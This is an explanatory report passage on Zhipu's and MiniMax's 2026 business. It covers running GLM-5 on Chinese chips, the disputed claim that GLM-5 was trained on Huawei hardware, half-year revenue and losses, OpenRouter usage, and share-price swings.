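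Even after Zhipu's price increases, Chinese API prices were on average around 10% to 20% of foreign competitors', UBS analyst Xiong Wei estimated in September, according to Lucia (2026), in *Better Models Aren't Enough*. Xiong also saw that businesses had encouraged employees to use more AI, but rising bills were making them choose the cheapest model that could do each job. This should help companies like MiniMax win routine work, but it also makes it easy for customers to leave when a competitor charges less.

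### Running GLM-5 on Chinese chips

Since January 2025, Zhipu has been on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. This gives it a strong reason to use Chinese chips. Its technical report, *GLM-5*, describes how the company adapted the model to seven Chinese chip platforms: Huawei Ascend, Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Enflame. This work concerns inference rather than training.

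The report explains the work on Huawei's chips in the most detail. Zhipu wanted GLM-5 to fit on a single Huawei server, so it stored the experts as 4-bit numbers and most of the rest as 8-bit numbers. At 4 bits each, 744 billion parameters would take up about 372 gigabytes, compared with nearly 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits. The 8-bit parts make the real total somewhat higher.

Zhipu also wrote new software for the chips. One program combines the indexer's scoring and selection of tokens, so the chip can calculate while it fetches data. Another replaces 13 small operations with a single large one.

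Zhipu says one Chinese server then performed about as well as "dual-GPU international clusters" and halved the cost of working with long texts. The company does not name the foreign chips or give speeds in that part of the report, so these claims are hard to assess. The Decoder quotes Zhipu more modestly describing "reasonable throughput".

### Did Zhipu train GLM-5 on Huawei chips?

Around the launch of GLM-5, several websites reported that Zhipu had trained the model entirely on Huawei chips, using Huawei's MindSpore software. Machine Herald (2026), a news site, cited two other sites, WinBuzzer and Digital Applied, for the claim. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* attributed it to Reuters but noted that Zhipu had not confirmed it.

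Reuters did not report this in its launch story. It wrote that Zhipu had developed the model "using domestically manufactured chips for inference", including Huawei's. This wording is confusing because a company develops a model by training it, and inference comes afterwards. Reuters adds in the next paragraph that Beijing encourages companies to use Chinese chips for both training and inference, which makes the sentence even easier to misread. Zhipu most likely meant that GLM-5 could run on these chips. Caixin Global describes the same work as "deep inference adaptation".

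Machine Herald's other citation is no stronger. Digital Applied (2026) lists GLM-5's training hardware as unconfirmed and notes that Reuters wrote only about inference. Machine Herald may have used an earlier version of the page.

Some of the confusion may come from GLM-Image, a smaller model that Zhipu announced in January and did train on Huawei chips. The software company Verdent describes that training in a developer guide, also titled *GLM-5*, and adds that Zhipu was "scaling that to a 100,000-chip cluster for GLM-5". The guide gives the release date only as 10–15 February, so Verdent may have written it before the launch.

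There are good reasons to doubt the claim. Zhipu publicised the Huawei training of GLM-Image, and training its flagship the same way would have been a much bigger achievement. But the flagship's press release, *GLM-5 Launch Signals a New Era in AI*, does not mention training hardware. Zhipu also used a standard PyTorch function to keep GLM-5's reinforcement learning stable, which makes it less likely that it used MindSpore, as claimed. This doesn't rule out Huawei chips, since PyTorch can run on them too.

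The claim is therefore probably false, but it is unclear which chips Zhipu did use. It may have rented American chips or had some from before the restrictions. According to a DigiTimes headline listed beside Li's *Z.ai widens lead over MiniMax* (2026), Zhipu was reportedly seeking custom chips to reduce its dependence on Nvidia, which suggests it still used Nvidia's chips for something.

iFlytek made a much clearer claim when it presented Spark X2 as trained entirely on Chinese chips. If that is right, Chinese chips could already train a commercial language model by February. It doesn't show that they could train one as large as GLM-5, or do so at a competitive cost.

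### A larger Chinese chip cluster

By August, Zhipu was running models on more than 100,000 Chinese chips, according to its interim results. The same number appears in Verdent's guide, but Zhipu describes a cluster for inference, so its results don't support the guide's claim about training.

GLM-5.3-Flash, released that month, was the first model Zhipu served to a very large number of users entirely on Chinese chips. This suggests that Zhipu still needed other chips for at least some customers when demand for GLM-5 rose in February.

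The chips' main weakness was the size and speed of their memory, which made a context window of 1 million tokens particularly difficult. Zhipu used separate groups of chips to process images, read prompts and write answers, so that it could expand each group as needed. An agent running GLM-5.3 also helped its engineers write and improve the software. Zhipu reports that the service became three times as fast on the same hardware and that, for coding, Chinese chips now offer similar value to mainstream imported ones.

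Other companies cannot easily check that comparison. GLM-5.3-Flash also has 18 billion active parameters, less than half as many as GLM-5, and Zhipu designed it to be cheap. Chinese chips might compare less well on a larger model.

Zhipu still gets computing power from a mix of clusters it owns, clusters it rents and computing services it buys, its board secretary, Xiao Lei, said on an earnings call, according to Yicai. Xiao said the industry's question was now whether running these models on Chinese chips made economic sense, rather than whether the chips could run them at all. DeepSeek's arrangement with Huawei for V4 is consistent with that view, since DeepSeek expected to serve more customers once Huawei shipped more chips.

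### Revenue and losses

Zhipu and MiniMax published half-year results in late August. The figures in the table come from Zhipu's announcement, 卜's *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%* (2026), Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) and Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026). Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. The adjusted loss excludes items such as share-based pay and changes in the value of financial instruments.

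| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Growth from a year earlier | 400% | 283% |
| Share of revenue from API and platform services | 86.5% | 63.4% |
| Gross margin | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
| Adjusted loss | about $292 million | $293 million |
| Change in adjusted loss | +12% | +111% |
| Annualised revenue, August | $1.6 billion | $800 million |

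Zhipu and MiniMax both changed what they mainly sell. A year earlier, Zhipu had earned 85% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own machines, while MiniMax had earned 70% from its apps, such as the video generator Hailuo. By 2026, both made most of their money from developers and businesses using their models through the cloud. MiniMax also earned 61% of its revenue outside mainland China.

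Both companies' net losses fell by 11% to 12%, but their adjusted losses, which are a better guide to the business, were larger than a year earlier. TMTPost's *MiniMax 的中报魔术* summarises MiniMax's half-year as a shrinking loss and faster spending.

MiniMax's adjusted loss more than doubled, more because of its research and development spending than its low prices. That spending rose by 139%, compared with 34% at Zhipu. It was over 14 times MiniMax's gross profit, so even a much higher margin would have left a large loss. Huxiu calculates that the increase in Zhipu's gross profit also fell short, covering less than 30% of the increase in its research spending.

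The August figures are one month's revenue multiplied by 12, which is why they are much higher than the half-year totals suggest. Zhipu's $1.6 billion implies revenue of about $133 million in August, almost as much as in the whole first half. Most of this growth came about six months after the holiday launches, when Zhipu was selling newer models. GLM-5 may have brought in customers who stayed, but the company's results don't separate its contribution from that of later releases.

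Zhipu says that its cost of producing a token fell by 80% from the start of the year while its average API price doubled, which is hard to reconcile with its profits. In 2025 its API business had a gross margin of 18.9%, so every $1.00 of sales cost about $0.81 to provide. After these changes, the same tokens would sell for about $2.01 and cost $0.16, a margin of 92%, but the API margin in the first half was only 24.6%.

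Timing probably explains part of the gap, since the price figure runs to late August and the half-year accounts end in June. The cost figure may also apply mainly to the Chinese chip cluster, and the API price may not include subscriptions. If the claimed savings apply to most of Zhipu's business, its margin should rise sharply in the second half.

Zhipu also reports that its ten largest customers used the model 98 times as much as at the start of the year, while total use grew about 40-fold. Zhipu may increasingly depend on a few companies, but it chose the ten by revenue, which favours customers whose use had grown quickly.

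### Moonshot and use on OpenRouter

Moonshot had no listed shares and published less about its business. Recode China AI reports that Moonshot's overseas API revenue quadrupled between November 2025 and mid-February, but the size of that business is unclear without the original amount. Kimi K2.5 had been out for only about three weeks by then, so some of the growth probably came before its release.

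Developers can switch easily between companies' models on OpenRouter, so its usage data shows which ones they choose. In August, Zhipu put GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter and the coding service OpenCode under the name Ox-Alpha, much as it had tested GLM-5 as Pony Alpha. Zhipu says the model was the most used on both services within a week and processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days. That averages over 10 trillion a day, about 250 times Pony Alpha's first-day total, although Pony Alpha's figure covers only OpenRouter.

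Overall traffic rose by more than 20%, according to Zhipu, so Ox-Alpha did not just take users from other models. But an anonymous trial is weak evidence of what people will pay for, especially if it was free, as Pony Alpha was. DeepSeek's second and fifth places on OpenRouter in July are better evidence because its V4 models were ordinary products by then. These rankings don't show Chinese models' share of all use. OpenRouter attracts developers who care about cost, so Chinese models probably do better there than among large companies.

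### Share prices

Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January at HK$116.20 a share, which valued it at $7.1 billion. MiniMax listed the same month. The table shows Zhipu's share price over time, with figures from Huxiu and Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Zhipu's share price | Multiple of the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January (offer price) | HK$116.20 | 1 |
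| 22 June (highest point during the day) | HK$2,980 | 25.6 |
| 31 August (close) | HK$1,195 | 10.3 |
| 1 September (midday) | HK$1,230 | 10.6 |

Zhipu's shares rose 34% on the day it released GLM-5, according to Hugging Face. Recode China AI reports a one-day rise of over 40% after the price increase and the announcement of more chip partners. It doesn't give the date, and the two figures may refer to different days. The new model, the higher prices and the chip partners became news at nearly the same time, so it is hard to tell which mattered most to investors. By then, Zhipu's market value was approaching that of Baidu, which has over $18 billion in annual revenue.

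Zhipu's shares fell more than 9% when DeepSeek released V4 but continued to rise into June. Huxiu puts the company's market value at HK$556 billion at the end of August. With the same number of shares, it would have been worth almost HK$1.4 trillion (about $177 billion) at the June peak, around 177 times its annualised revenue of $1 billion in early July. By the end of August, the shares had fallen 60% from their peak and annualised revenue had risen 60%, which brought the ratio down to about 44.

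MiniMax's shares traded at HK$314 on 27 August, after rising 3.6% that morning on its results, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss* (2026). In a headline earlier that month, Yicai attributed falls in both companies' shares to a shrinking "scarcity premium". Investors had few listed Chinese model developers to choose from in January, but could divide their money among more AI companies as others came to the market.

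In October, Peng reported that Kuaishou's video business, Kling, had chosen banks for a listing worth more than $1 billion, and that the chipmaker Biren was seeking about $510 million. DeepSeek, which had no outside investors in February, was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's support.
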